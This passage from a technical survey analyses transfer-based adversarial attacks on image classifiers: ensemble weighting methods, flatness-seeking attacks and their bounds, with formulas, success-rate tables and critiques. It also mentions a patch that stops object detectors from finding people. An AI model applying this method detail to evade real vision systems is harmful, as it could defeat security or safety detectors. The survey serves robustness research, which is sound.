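which compares the damage it does to each other member with the damage that member's own gradient does. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The constant β is 10 by default, which makes the weights sensitive to small differences. If one of two members does 80% as much damage to the other as the other's own gradient does, and the reverse figure is 60%, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

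AdaEA's second change is a filter that sets the ensemble's gradient to zero at pixels where the members' gradients conflict. Each member's gradient at a pixel is a vector of three numbers, one per colour channel, and the filter applies where the average cosine between the members' vectors is −0.3 or lower. With four members the average cannot fall below −1/3, so the filter affects only pixels where their directions almost cancel, for example when two members point one way and two the other. Without the filter, the sign function would turn the small remainder into a full-sized step.

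*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes a related method that works on whole gradients. The method compares the signs of each member's gradient with the signs of the other members' mean gradient. If the signs conflict overall, it removes the part of that member's gradient that opposes the mean.

Chen, Yin and colleagues used two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, with 20 steps of I-FGSM at 8/255, and attacked four larger models from each family. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA raised the average success rate from 26.6% to 45.1%. On ImageNet, it raised the average only from 46.4% to 49.4%, with gains of 5 points on transformer targets and 1 point on convolutional ones.

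They also varied the surrogates on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over three targets from each family.

| Surrogates | Plain, convolutional targets | AdaEA, convolutional targets | Plain, transformer targets | AdaEA, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 50.9% | 56.8% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Three transformers | 36.7% | 36.5% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| One of each | 9.5% | 22.3% | 6.6% | 30.1% |
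| Two of each | 31.6% | 42.9% | 24.4% | 51.0% |

AdaEA helped far more when the ensemble mixed architecture families. This fits the idea that convolutional gradients outweigh transformer gradients in a plain average on CIFAR-10. Raising β improved transfer to transformers and reduced transfer to convolutional networks, which also fits. The weights and the filter seem to fix much the same problem. In a separate test, the weights alone added 12.5 points and the filter alone added 15.1, but together they added only 17.5.

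In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, SVRE improved I-FGSM by 3 points but worsened MI-FGSM by 14. This was not a fair test of SVRE, because Chen, Yin and colleagues ran it with four inner steps, whereas Xiong and colleagues had used 16 for an ensemble of that size.

### Disagreement as information

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that SVRE and AdaEA suppress differences between members that would help against unfamiliar targets, especially those from another architecture family. Their attack, SMER, lets each member perturb the image separately.

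SMER has an inner loop like SVRE's, with 16 steps for four members, but leaves out the correction. Each inner step uses the gradient of one member. The order is random, as in NAMEA, and every member has a turn before any repeats. The attack divides each gradient by its overall size before adding it to the running total:

$$\tilde g_{k+1}=\tilde\mu\,\tilde g_k+\frac{\nabla\ell(\omega_{\xi_k}f_{\xi_k}(\tilde x_k),y)}{\|\nabla\ell(\omega_{\xi_k}f_{\xi_k}(\tilde x_k),y)\|_1}$$

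Here $\tilde\mu$ is the inner decay factor, $\xi_k$ is the current member, $f$ gives its raw output scores, and ω is its weight. The division prevents any member from dominating because its gradients are larger.

After computing each gradient, SMER adjusts the weights. Its reward is the loss of the whole weighted ensemble on the current image,

$$R=\ell\Big(\sum_i\omega_i f_i(\tilde x_k),\,y\Big)$$

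and it takes a small gradient step on the weights that lowers $-\ln R$. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although the update is ordinary gradient descent. The weights probably matter less than the name suggests. A weight scales one member's output scores, which makes that member look more or less confident and so alters the direction of its gradient somewhat. It cannot make the member's contribution larger, because the division removes any difference in size.

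The reward also comes entirely from the surrogates. Raising the weight of a member that is already badly fooled increases the reward, even if that member has little in common with the target.

Tang and colleagues used two small surrogates from each family to attack five convolutional networks and six transformers, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table shows average success with MI-FGSM and with TI-DIM, which smooths the gradient and randomly resizes and pads the image.

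| Ensemble attack | MI-FGSM, convolutional targets | MI-FGSM, transformer targets | TI-DIM, convolutional targets | TI-DIM, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.8% | 78.5% | 73.0% | 45.7% |
| SVRE | 85.4% | 74.8% | 82.0% | 55.7% |
| AdaEA | 82.4% | 82.4% | 75.4% | 55.6% |
| SMER | 90.8% | 88.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |

With MI-FGSM, SVRE improved transfer to convolutional targets but reduced it to transformers, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' argument. With TI-DIM, it improved transfer to both. SMER came first in all four columns, but with I-FGSM it was nearly level with AdaEA on transformers (75.6% against 75.4%).

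SMER is close to the missing test of SVRE's inner loop without the correction. With four convolutional surrogates and MI-FGSM, the success rate against three adversarially trained networks was 44.0% for the plain attack, 54.2% for SVRE and 62.1% for SMER, so the correction is evidently not needed for a large gain. However, SMER also changes the weights, the order of the members and the scaling of the gradients. Tang and colleagues' ablation added the weights first and the one-member steps second, so it doesn't show how well one-member steps work with fixed weights.

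The team also measured how far each attack's update differed from the ensemble's mean gradient, using the reciprocal of the cosine between them. SMER's discrepancy fell at first, then rose steeply. It also kept rising for SVRE and AdaEA, even though both aim to reduce it. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of converging in a few steps within a tight budget.

### Diverse members that agree at one point

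Part of the dispute comes from using one word for two quantities. The diversity of an ensemble describes how differently its members respond across many images. With $g_i(x)$ for member $i$'s gradient at image $x$, one measure is

$$D=1-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\cos(g_i(x),g_j(x))\big]$$

averaged over all pairs of members. Agreement describes the members at a single image, the one where the attack ends:

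$$A(x_{\text{adv}})=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(g_i(x_{\text{adv}}),g_j(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Choosing the members fixes $D$ before the attack starts, but $A$ depends on where the attack moves the image. Two attacks on the same ensemble can therefore end with very different values of $A$.

An ensemble can be diverse and still agree at the end. Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances that an attack has moved an image in two directions, and suppose the attack losses of two members are

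$$L_1=-v+u^2,\qquad L_2=-v-u^2$$

The two members have gradients $(2u,-1)$ and $(-2u,-1)$. The cosine between these gradients is −0.88 at $u=2$ and averages −0.34 over $u$ from −2 to 2, so the members are diverse. But at $u=0$ the gradients are identical.

The average of the two losses is $-v$ for every $u$, so a plain ensemble attack does not favor $u=0$. Yet at $u=2$ the first member's loss is 4 higher than at $u=0$, and the second member's is 4 lower. The attack may be failing on the first member while lowering the second's loss further than it needs to. An attack that rewards agreement would move towards $u=0$, where both members are equally fooled. The common weakness attack includes a component for this purpose, the cosine similarity encourager.

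*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which attacks object detectors instead of classifiers, selects ensemble members for gradient diversity. It averages the gradient similarity of every pair of candidate models over a sample of inputs, starts with the least similar pair and adds other models one at a time. The attack can still be optimized for agreement among the selected models' gradients.

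SVRE and AdaEA's filter handle disagreement during the attack without changing the members. SMER uses the members' differences by taking steps on one member at a time, but the members don't have to disagree on the final image. An attacker could therefore pick diverse members, use them one at a time and still look for an image on which they agree.

Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the approaches are compatible. They found that SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the common weakness attack all improved when combined with SEA, their method of drawing different members at each step. In another test, they attacked four defended models with MI-FGSM and found that adding a fourth surrogate helped almost as much when each step used only three of the four. The attack succeeded 30.8% of the time with the same three surrogates throughout, 35.1% with three drawn from the pool of four at each step,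 and 35.2% with all four at every step.

None of this establishes that agreement at the final image causes transfer. Tang and colleagues' discrepancy measure doesn't show whether the members agreed with each other. It compares an attack's update with the ensemble's mean gradient, and an update built from one member at a time, as in SMER, will naturally differ from that mean. So the fact that SMER had the largest discrepancy and transferred best doesn't count against a causal link.

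### Independent comparisons

All three attacks did well in the papers that introduced them, but other researchers' results are less consistent. When Yang and colleagues (2025) compared them using four fixed surrogates, AdaEA beat the plain attack by only 1 point, while SVRE beat it by 7 and SMER by 8. Crafting 1,000 images took SVRE 37 minutes, AdaEA 89 and SMER 93, compared with 6 for SEA.

In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-101 with three convolutional surrogates and a perturbation limit of 8/255. SVRE succeeded on 25.1% of images and AdaEA on 29.8%, both below plain MI-FGSM at 32.2%. If SVRE and AdaEA ran without momentum, the fairer comparison is with I-FGSM, which has no momentum and succeeded on only 12.3%. PGN, which penalises steep gradients, reached 58.2% with no special treatment of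 disagreement between members.

The broadest comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its four surrogates, all convolutional, are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. It also covers three attacks that build an ensemble from variants of a single network. Ghost Networks randomly drops units and perturbs skip connections. LGV trains the network further at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. MBA fine-tunes the network to estimate a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over plausible weights, and then samples weights from it.

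The benchmark's overall averages include the surrogates, so the averages below cover only the unseen models, which are four transformers or transformer hybrids and five defences.

| Attack | Transformers and hybrids | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Common weakness attack | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Ghost Networks | 24.7% | 34.5% |
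| LGV | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform equal averaging. SVRE, AdaEA and SMER were all within 2 points of the plain ensemble on both groups of targets, and the common weakness attack did much worse. However, the benchmark doesn't test AdaEA where it should help most, because none of the surrogates is a transformer. It is unclear why SVRE helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments but not in this benchmark. The two studies used different surrogates and targets, and may have used different settings.

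Wang and colleagues also remark that ensembles made from one model, such as Ghost Networks, tend to do worse because their members lack diversity. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but Inception v3 on only 51.6%, which suggests that it used ResNet-50 alone and was compared with attacks that used four different networks. It still fooled Visformer, one of the hybrids, on 41.5% of images, compared with 26.2% for MI-FGSM with a single ResNet-50. MBA, which also samples variants of one model, had the highest average on both groups of targets. A shared starting model therefore doesn't prevent good transfer, though MBA's success could come from the fine-tuning as much as from differences between the sampled models.

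## Searching for a flat minimum shared by all members

The common weakness attack is the best-known attempt to build flatness into an ensemble attack. Chen and colleagues derived it from an estimate of how much effectiveness an adversarial example loses on a model it was not built for. One part of the attack searches for flat regions, and the other, the cosine similarity encourager, searches for points where the members' gradients have similar directions.

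### The cost of missing a target's minimum

Let $x$ be an adversarial example and $p_i$ the minimum of model $i$'s attack loss that lies nearest to it. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so a Taylor expansion around $p_i$ has no linear term:

$$L(f_i(x),y)\approx L(f_i(p_i),y)+\tfrac12(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss at $p_i$. Averaging both sides over all possible models gives an estimate of the population loss.

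The first term is the loss at each model's own minimum. Chen and colleagues don't try to reduce it, citing proofs that a neural network's local minima are almost as low as its global one. Those proofs concern the weights of a network in training, so they provide little evidence about minima over the pixels of one image. The second term is the loss added when the image is away from each model's minimum, and the attack is designed to reduce this term.

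With a single pixel, the extra loss is $\tfrac12hd^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $d$ is the distance to the target's minimum. If the minimum is 1 away, the extra loss is 0.5 when the curvature is 1 and 2 when the curvature is 4. A minimum 2 away with a curvature of 1 also gives an extra loss of 2, so doubling the distance raises the loss as much as quadrupling the curvature.

For real images, Chen and colleagues bound the average cost by separating the two factors:

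$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i(x-p_i)\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

The Frobenius norm $\|H_i\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, measures sharpness. A common weakness is a point where both factors are small, so the loss is flat and every model has a minimum nearby.

### Are curvature and distance unrelated?

The proof of the bound requires curvature $h$ and squared distance $d^2$ to be uncorrelated across models, although the paper states this assumption for distance rather than squared distance. Suppose one target has curvature 1 and distance 1, and another has curvature 4 and distance 2. The average of $hd^2$ is then 8.5, but the product of average curvature and average squared distance is only 6.25, so the bound fails. If the distances are swapped so that the sharper target is nearer, the average of $hd^2$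 is 4 and the bound holds.

The second case may be more typical. On a quadratic loss the gradient at $x$ is $hd$, so for a given gradient $g$ the minimum is $g/h$ away and the loss at $x$ exceeds its minimum by $g^2/2h$. With a gradient of 2, a curvature of 1 puts the minimum 2 away with an excess loss of 2, while a curvature of 4 puts it 0.5 away with an excess loss of only 0.5, so the sharper loss does better here. Flattening the loss therefore helps only if it doesn't also move the minima farther away, and the bound can't rule out such a move.

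The bound is also loose in high dimensions. If a 224-by-224 colour image has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the true curvature term is the squared distance, but the Frobenius norm multiplies it by about 388. The proof first uses a tighter measure, the largest curvature in any direction, then replaces it with the Frobenius norm.

A more basic difficulty is that the gradient may not be zero at the nearest minimum. The correct label's log-probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The lowest point within the perturbation budget may therefore lie on its edge, where the loss is still sloping and the missing linear term matters.

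Finally, the attacker can bring only the surrogates' minima together, not the target's. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues assume that the models' minima follow a Gaussian distribution and that the surrogates are random draws from it. A statistical test can then compare how widely the minima scatter around two candidate points. By the theorem's formula, with six surrogates, one scatter must be about five times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

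### The flatness step

Computing the Hessian's norm and its gradient would take third derivatives of the loss. The attack instead adapts sharpness-aware minimisation to search for flat points in pixel space rather than flat weights. It first moves the image a short way uphill, to approximate the worst nearby point:

$$x_t^r=\text{clip}\big(x_t+r\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{ens}}(x_t))\big)$$

It then computes a new gradient there and takes a longer step downhill:

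$$x_t^f=\text{clip}\big(x_t^r-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{ens}}(x_t^r))\big)$$

The total displacement $x_t^f-x_t$ goes into the momentum term in place of the ordinary gradient. (In the experiments, the ensemble loss comes from the members' averaged logits.)

An invented example shows why this favours flat minima. After a nudge of 1, a sharp minimum with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 4 has a loss of 2, while a flat minimum with a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1 has a loss of 1. An attack that minimises the loss after the nudge therefore picks the flat minimum, even though its loss before the nudge is higher.

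Chen and colleagues describe their objective as only the rise in loss, not the loss itself, and report that this worked better. A flat spot where no model is fooled would satisfy the objective as described. But the attack still lowers the loss, because its downhill step is about three times as long as its uphill one (3.2 pixel levels against 1.1).

### From distance to agreement

The encourager is meant to shrink the other factor, the distance to the members' minima. Near its minimum, a member's gradient is about $g_i=H_i(x-p_i)$, so $x-p_i=H_i^{-1}g_i$. With $M$ as the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$ among the members,

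$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|x-p_i\|_2^2\le M\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|_2^2=M\Big[\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\Big\|_2^2-2\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j\Big]$$

At a minimum of the ensemble loss, the members' gradients sum to zero, so the first term in the brackets disappears. Chen and colleagues conclude that increasing the dot products between gradients brings the members' minima closer together. They maximise cosine similarities instead, because maximising dot products could make the gradients explode and would not combine well with the flatness step.

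That switch removes the part of the argument that works. If the gradients sum to zero, then $-2\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j$ is exactly $\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$, so the only way to lower the bound is to shrink the gradients. When they all have the same length $s$, the condition becomes

$$ns^2+n(n-1)s^2\,\bar c=0,\qquad \bar c=-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between members. For two members it is always −1, and for six it is always −0.2. Shrinking two opposed gradients from length 1 to length 0.1 makes the bound 100 times smaller without changing their cosine at all.

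When gradients that sum to zero have unequal lengths, their average cosine can vary, but a higher cosine can come with a larger bound. Three gradients of length 1 that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/2. Gradients of 1, 1 and −2 along one line also sum to zero and have a higher average cosine, −1/3, but their squared lengths add up to 6 instead of 3, which doubles the bound. The theorem better supports an attack such as PGN, which penalises large gradients directly.

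The factor $M$ is also a problem because it contains the inverse of the Hessian, so it grows as the loss gets flatter. With one pixel, lowering the curvature from 4 to 1 raises $M$ from 1/16 to 1. Chen and colleagues treat flatness and closeness as separate goals that an attack can pursue together, but in their bounds, progress on one loosens the guarantee for the other.

Their measurements suggest that the attack does not end where the gradients cancel. The average cosine between the six surrogates' gradients was 0.185 with MI-FGSM and 0.193 with the full common weakness attack, far from −0.2. The paper doesn't specify whether these averages include each model's comparison with itself. If they do, removing those comparisons lowers the averages to about 0.022 and 0.032, close to the reported cosines between surrogates and targets, 0.024 and 0.032. Either way, the encourager barely changed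 the similarity between the members' gradients.

### How the encourager works

The algorithm has a sounder basis than the bound. Within each step of the attack, it makes a copy of the image and moves the copy downhill on one member after another. Each member's gradient is therefore taken at a point that the previous members have already shifted. For two members with step size β, averaging over both orders gives a total displacement of approximately

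$$-\beta(g_i+g_j)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\nabla(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

The first part is the plain ensemble step, and the second moves towards points where the gradients have a larger dot product.

The two-member example from the previous section, with losses $-v+u^2$ and $-v-u^2$, shows the effect. From $u=2$ with β = 0.1, a step on the first member moves $u$ to 1.6, and a step on the second moves it back only to 1.92. Starting with the second member gives 2.4 and then 1.92. Either way, the image drifts towards $u=0$, where the members agree.

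The final version of the attack rescales every gradient to length 1, which turns the dot product into a cosine. In the example, this makes the drift much weaker, and $u$ falls only to 1.9997.

The derivation also requires β to be very small, but the experiments set it to 50. The other step sizes are in units where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If β uses the same units, a single inner step would have a Euclidean length of 50, about twice that of the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 16/255, and clipping would remove most of it. The expansion is not reliable for steps that large, and it becomes plausible that the loop works simply by giving every member's gradient the same length, so that none can dominate the others.

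The full attack combines the two halves. It first moves the image uphill using the ensemble gradient, as in the flatness step. Then, instead of taking the usual downhill step, it goes through the members one at a time, using rescaled gradients and a separate momentum term. It updates the outer momentum with the displacement from the original image to the end of this loop, then moves each pixel by α according to the sign of the updated momentum.

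The encourager uses no more gradient computations than MI-FGSM, while the flatness step and the full attack use twice as many. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the full attack's success, since with five steps it beat the other attacks in the comparison at every number of steps tested.

### Results with six surrogates

Chen and colleagues attacked the 1,000 NIPS 2017 images in ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called XCiT-S12. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary models, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences. In an appendix, they repeat the experiment with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates.

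The table gives average success rates by type of target. The transformer group consists of ViT-B/16, Swin-S and the hybrid MaxViT-T.

| Targets | Surrogates | MI-FGSM | With flatness step | With encourager | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ordinary convolutional | Four ResNets | 85.1% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| 13 ordinary convolutional | All six | 86.3% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Three ordinary transformers | Four ResNets | 58.3% | 67.7% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
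| Three ordinary transformers | All six | 63.8% | 73.2% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Eight adversarially trained | Four ResNets | 34.8% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| Eight adversarially trained | All six | 37.2% | 43.4% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

With six surrogates, the flatness step raised attack success on all 31 targets, by 6.3 points on average. The smallest gain was 1.3 points on ResNet-152, where MI-FGSM already succeeded on 96.6% of images. With four ResNets as surrogates, it raised success on 30 of the 31 targets. The exception was NRP, a defence that cleans images with a trained network, where success fell from 77.0% to 68.8%.

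The encourager made a much larger difference with six surrogates, raising average success over all 31 targets from 71.6% to 90.7%. Its gains were also less even, with the largest on two adversarially trained XCiT models, from 22.8% to 77.5% and from 19.8% to 71.0%. Both models are larger members of the same family as one of the surrogates and were trained with the same published recipe. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the 30-point gain on ViT-B/16 to its similarity to a surrogate. They argue that the encourager needs only one similar surrogate, whose influence is overwhelmed by the other members in a plain average.

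The full attack, which combines the flatness step and the encourager, averaged 90.8% success, less than 0.1 points above the encourager alone. Many ordinary targets had little room for improvement, but the adversarially trained ones had plenty, and success on them rose by only 0.4 points. These averages barely support Chen and colleagues' claim that the combination improves success further.

The overlap is clearer without the outer momentum. Adding the flatness step to the encourager then lowered success on all 16 ordinary targets, from about 90% to 85% on average, but raised it on all eight adversarially trained ones, from 73.6% to 76.5%. If the two halves improved separate factors of the same bound, success should have risen on both groups. The full attack also ranks lower among its competitors at a perturbation budget of 4/255, so its lead depends on the budget.

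Other evidence supports the role of flatness without relying on an encourager. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) introduces an attack that flattens both the loss and its gradient, and tests it using every pair of four convolutional networks as surrogates, averaging each pair's logits. The attack had the highest success rate of the gradient-based attacks for all six pairs, including against adversarially trained targets.

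However, putting more effort into flatness does not help on every type of target. In Chen and colleagues' six-surrogate experiment, RAP, which searches longer for the worst nearby point, reached 51% on adversarially trained targets, compared with 43.4% for the flatness step. On transformers, RAP reached 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the flatness step. RAP needed 170 times as many gradient computations.

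### What the two robust members add

The encourager's success depends heavily on the ensemble's members, as the two ensembles in the table show. Adding the two adversarially trained surrogates raised success on adversarially trained targets by 37.9 points with the encourager, compared with 2.4 points with MI-FGSM. The robust members evidently held useful information that averaging logits almost entirely failed to use.

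The effect on ordinary transformers was nearly as large. With four ResNets, the encourager lowered success on all three by an average of 3.3 points, while the flatness step raised it by 9.4. With six surrogates, the encourager added 24 points and the flatness step again added 9.4. The flatness step worked about as well on transformers whether or not the ensemble contained one, but the encourager helped only when it did.

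The same reversal occurred with SSA, a stronger base attack that randomly changes the image's frequency components. With the four ResNets as surrogates, adding the common weakness attack to SSA lowered average success on the three transformers from 84.1% to 77.1%. With all six surrogates, it raised average success from 84.5% to 88.2%.

A third ensemble, made up of ordinarily trained Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, helps to rule out an effect peculiar to ResNets. Against the adversarially trained targets, the full attack reached about 37%, compared with 34.9% for MI-FGSM. On the transformers, the encourager gained 2.6 points and the flatness step 8.3. With more varied convolutional members, the encourager did no harm on the transformers, but the added variety did not make up for the absence of the two robust members.

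These results also help explain the attack's poor performance in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where all four surrogates were ordinary convolutional networks. The attack fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, while the plain ensemble fooled it on 99.4%. If the attack had found a weakness common to every surrogate, it should not have done worse than the plain ensemble on one of them.

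The comparison does not show which property of the extra members matters, because adding them enlarges the ensemble and introduces both adversarial training and the first transformer. Robustness probably matters for the adversarially trained convolutional targets. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50, for instance, adding the two members raised the encourager's success rate from 35.7% to 73.5%. For ordinary transformers, the gain could come from XCiT's architecture, its training or both. Running the attack with an ordinary XCiT, and then with only the robust ResNet, would separate these effects.

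Work on single surrogates suggests that how a surrogate is trained affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* crafted adversarial images from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and found the most striking transfer when surrogate and target were both adversarially trained. However, a more robust model is not necessarily a better ensemble member, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no clear correlation between robustness and transfer among defended CIFAR-10 models.

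The gains from robust members also fit the idea that the encourager works mainly by giving members equal influence. Adversarial training tends to make gradients smaller, so a robust model may have little influence when logits are averaged but an equal share once every gradient is scaled to length 1. SVRE also visits members separately, but it pulls each gradient towards the ensemble's and reached only 43.4% on the adversarially trained targets, so separate visits are not enough by themselves. Chen and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a plain attack on the average of unit-length gradients.

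Their experiment on object detectors gives this idea only partial support. They trained a printed-style patch on two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and measured how well other detectors still found people. On six unseen detectors, average precision was 37.4% with a patch from the plain ensemble and 12.4% with one from the common weakness attack. The plain-ensemble patch looked much like one trained on YOLOv5 alone, so the researchers suspected that YOLOv5 had dominated the average. Yet that patch reduced YOLOv3's precision to 8.1% and YOLOv5's only to 19.2%, so its appearance may not reliably show which detector dominated.

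## Whether flatness itself causes transfer

The flatness step in the common weakness attack raised success on almost every target, but that doesn't prove that the images transferred because the loss around them was flat, since the step also changed which gradients the attack followed. This question is easier to study in attacks on a single surrogate, because several of them seek flatness without any ensemble diversity.

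### Three measures of flatness

Let ℓ(x) be the surrogate's ordinary loss at the altered image x. The attacker wants this loss to be high. In the formulas below, x must stay within the perturbation budget.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2022, judges an image by the worst point near it, where the surrogate is least fooled:

$$\max_x\ \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\ \ell(x')$$

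The inner minimum equals the loss at x minus the largest drop within distance r, so RAP rewards a high loss as well as flatness. An image whose loss of 9 drops by at most 5 within that distance scores 4. An image whose loss of 4 drops by at most 0.5 scores only 3.5, although it is ten times flatter.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, measure flatness by the steepest gradient nearby. Their attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), aims for

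$$\max_x\Big[\ell(x)-\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le r}\|\nabla\ell(x')\|_2\Big]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the steepest point would be too expensive, so PGN draws 20 random points around the image at each step. At each point it computes the gradient $g'$, moves a short distance α in the direction that lowers the loss, and computes a second gradient $g^*$. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the steepness, which gives the update

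$$g'+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(g^*-g')=(1-\delta)\,g'+\delta\,g^*,\qquad \delta=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

Ge and colleagues set δ to 0.5, so the penalised update is the mean of two gradients. PGN averages this update over the 20 points and adds the result to the momentum.

Ge and colleagues stated the link between flatness and transfer as an assumption, without a theory to support it. They tested it by adding the penalty to existing attacks on Inception v3, using one random neighbour per step. Average success on seven unseen models rose by 5.3 points with I-FGSM and 7.2 points with MI-FGSM. They also plotted the loss around two adversarial images along two random directions. With 268,203 pixel values per image, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the steepest one, so the plots can miss the directions in which the loss drops fastest.

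The third measure comes from Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, which they revised in 2025. Their attack, MEF, looks for the nearby point $c$ with the worst surroundings and maximises the average loss there:

$$\max_x\ \min_{\|c-x\|_\infty\le r_1}\ \mathbb{E}_{\|x'-c\|_\infty\le r_2}\,[\ell(x')]$$

The researchers start from a true measure of flatness, the average difference between the loss at $c$ and the loss around it. They then assume that the loss at $c$ is about the same as at $x$, so the two losses cancel and only the average loss around $c$ remains. Like RAP, MEF therefore favours images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, whether or not the loss is level.

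To save computation, MEF draws 20 random points, shifts each slightly using gradients from the previous step, and computes one new gradient at each, rather than searching for $c$ directly. The printed algorithm shifts the points towards higher loss, while the formula requires shifting them towards lower loss, though this may be a misprint.

All of these neighbourhoods are large. With a budget of 16/255 per pixel, MEF samples points up to 32/255 from the image and PGN up to 48/255, three times the budget. The attacks compute their gradients on visibly noisy copies of the image, so they resemble data augmentation as much as a test of local flatness.

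### A bound with two kinds of sharpness

The main theoretical challenge comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*. They study the gap $D=\ell_G-\ell_F$ between the target's loss and the surrogate's. An image transfers well if the surrogate's loss is high and the gap is small. With $x_0$ as the original image and $\delta=x-x_0$ now denoting the perturbation, they bound the average squared gap:

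$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[D(x)^2]\le{}&\mathbb{E}\big[D(x_0)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x_0)\|^2\big]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\ell_F(x)\|^2\big]\\&+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\nabla^2\ell_F(x)_{ii}\big|\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line measures how much the models differ on the original image, in both loss and gradient. The second contains the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example. The third sums the absolute curvature along each pixel value, using the diagonal of the Hessian. $C$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the distribution of natural images.

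For a given pair of models and a perturbation of fixed length, the attacker can change only the slope and the curvature. Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the slope. Reducing the slope does not necessarily reduce the curvature, so they conclude that a flatter example does not necessarily transfer better.

They illustrate this with the function $\sin(u^2)$. Its first two peaks for positive $u$, at about 1.25 and 2.80, both have height 1 and slope 0, but the curvature is about 6.3 at the first and 31.4 at the second. An attack that used only the slope could not distinguish the two peaks.

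The second peak is sharper in the ordinary sense, because a small step away from it lowers the function more. The bound therefore counts against measuring flatness by the slope at a single point and favours a broader measure that includes curvature. The bound also sets only a maximum for the gap, so two images with different bounds could have the same gap.

Fan and colleagues assume that $\|\delta\|^2$ is small, but at 16/255 it can reach about 590 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Their formula for the target's loss also doesn't follow from their bound on the squared gap between the two losses. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10, the target's is 5 and the squared gap is at most 25. The formula gives a minimum of 75 for the target's squared loss, which is actually 25. The bound does support a simpler guarantee, that the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus the square root of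 the bound on the squared gap.

They also conclude that a surrogate only needs to make predictions close to the target's on the original images, and can differ from it in architecture and training data. Mahmood and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because transfer rates varied widely even though both models in each pair classified all the original images correctly. The bound also includes the difference between the models' gradients, which can be large even when their predictions are similar.

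### The attack built on the bound

Computing the curvature term directly would be expensive. Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA (theoretically provable attack), instead penalises the average slope at random points Δ around the image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\ell_F(x_0+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\,\|\nabla\ell_F(x_0+\delta+\Delta)\|_2$$

If the gradients around an image are all close to zero, the gradient can't change much there, so the curvature should be small too. TPA estimates the penalty from ten neighbours, using pairs of nearby gradients as PGN does.

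TPA images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 93.5% of the time and a Swin 91.0% in a test on 10,000 ImageNet images, with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The next best attack, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reached 82.3% and 77.1%, and RAP reached 62.6% and 60.8%. The comparison did not include PGN.

The most important comparison for the theory is between TPA and PGN. PGN also penalises slopes at random neighbours, so it should control curvature in much the same way as TPA. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks penalise only the slope at the adversarial example and so leave the curvature uncontrolled. One practical difference is that PGN uses the ordinary loss gradient at the neighbours, while TPA uses it only at the image itself.

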